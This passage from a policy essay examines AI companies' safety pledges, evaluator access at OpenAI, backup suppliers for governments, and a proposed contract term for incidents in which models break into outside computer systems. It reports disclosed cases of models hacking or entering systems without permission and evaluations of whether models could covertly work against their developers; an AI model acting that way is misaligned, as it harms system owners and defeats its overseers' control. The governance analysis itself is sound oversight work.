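OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

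Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it may still meet the pledge. For now, a government that relied on what Altman said in September has received something weaker within ten weeks.

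Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could make even generous access less useful to evaluators.

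### Second suppliers and public capability

A second supplier reduces what a government loses when a company abandons its pledge, though it doesn't make the company more likely to keep it. Any government with a budget can use this protection. It works best when an agency buys it early, while switching is still cheap.

A backup may fail if nobody has used it. An agency could run a tenth of its work on a second model and, once a year, move everything there for a day. If staff could finish only half their tasks that day, the agency would know that the backup covered only about half of its work. It should also check what could cut off both suppliers at once. Using two American developers would protect a European ministry if one company changed its policy, but not if export controls applied to both.

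A government can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, since the developer can't withdraw a copy the government already holds. Switzerland went further in September 2025, when its public universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Such a model can summarise documents, but it can't replace the strongest commercial systems.

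California's plan is at an earlier stage. SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and to report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. Researchers could use the cluster to examine models without asking a developer for computing power, though they would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one.

### Could binding rules make pledges weaker?

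A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. If one developer promises to halt training at a danger threshold and another promises only to "review the situation", California can penalise the first for continuing, while the second only has to carry out a review. Anthropic's separate compliance framework is consistent with this concern, although the company may just have wanted a clearer legal document.

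The EU's approach answers much of this objection, because both developers would have the same duty to reduce risk whatever they had promised. States could get part of this benefit by setting minimum requirements for a few subjects, such as security, and requiring companies to give notice before weakening any other commitment. A company that promised more than the minimum would still take on extra legal risk, but its competitors would also have to commit to something.

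Another worry is that legislators will lock in standards before anyone knows what works. Londono prefers flexible rules to prescriptive ones for this reason, and Anthropic's inconclusive threshold tests give the argument some support. The state laws largely avoid this problem by letting developers write their own standards, but this also lets developers weaken them. Procedural rules go out of date more slowly. For example, a duty to give 90 days' notice would still make sense if the tests had changed by 2030.

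Compliance costs can also favour large companies. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.4% of that revenue, but a company with $50 billion only 0.004%. The state laws limit this effect by exempting smaller companies from the framework duty. However, a small company could still build a dangerous model, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that it might need another law for that case.

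Closer supervision may also increase entrapment. Under the state laws, large developers regularly send officials confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally. If one of those models later caused a disaster, the public would ask why officials had done nothing, and the officials could not easily release the summaries to defend themselves.

Officials can reduce this risk by separating the people who check a developer from those who promote it. An inspector who publishes a critical report has not vouched for the company, but a minister who praises the inspection programme may seem to have. Officials could still be criticised, but they may face worse criticism afterwards if they knew nothing about a danger.

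### One promise from the Joint Commitment, rewritten

Each company that signed the Joint Commitment promised controls to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted. The promise does not cover what a company must do when the controls fail. A stronger version might include these terms.

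| Part | Proposed term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission | The incidents disclosed in 2026 |
| Deadline | The company stops the training or test at once, and tells the system's owner and the owner's government within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect the break-in | New York's and Illinois's reporting rules |
| Verifier | A government safety institute chooses an evaluator, which must confirm the repair before work resumes, and pays it from a fund that all the developers support | The Gujarat audit experiment |
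| Notice period | The company gives 90 days' public notice before weakening any term, and the old terms still cover models already in training | The gap in the states' 30-day rule |
| Consequence | The company loses a $250 million deposit if it hides a break-in or resumes work early | Quek's finding on refundable costs |

The company would have to sign these terms as a contract with a government, because otherwise they would only be another pledge. In return, the government could offer something such as the right to bid for certain work.

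The deposit has to be large because stopping training is expensive. Suppose that halting a training run costs a company $100 million and that it has a 50% chance of hiding a break-in. By staying silent, it would expect to lose half the deposit, so reporting the break-in would be cheaper only if the deposit were above $200 million. If better inspection raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the deposit would only need to exceed $125 million. A $1 million fine would be too small to deter the company in either case.

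In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline counted from when OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in would have expired at least 26 days before the company emailed Australia. The deadline would not have helped during the eight weeks after the break-in if OpenAI did not yet know about it, and a company could avoid the deadline by not looking for break-ins. The evaluator would therefore need the right to search the company's activity logs without waiting for a report.
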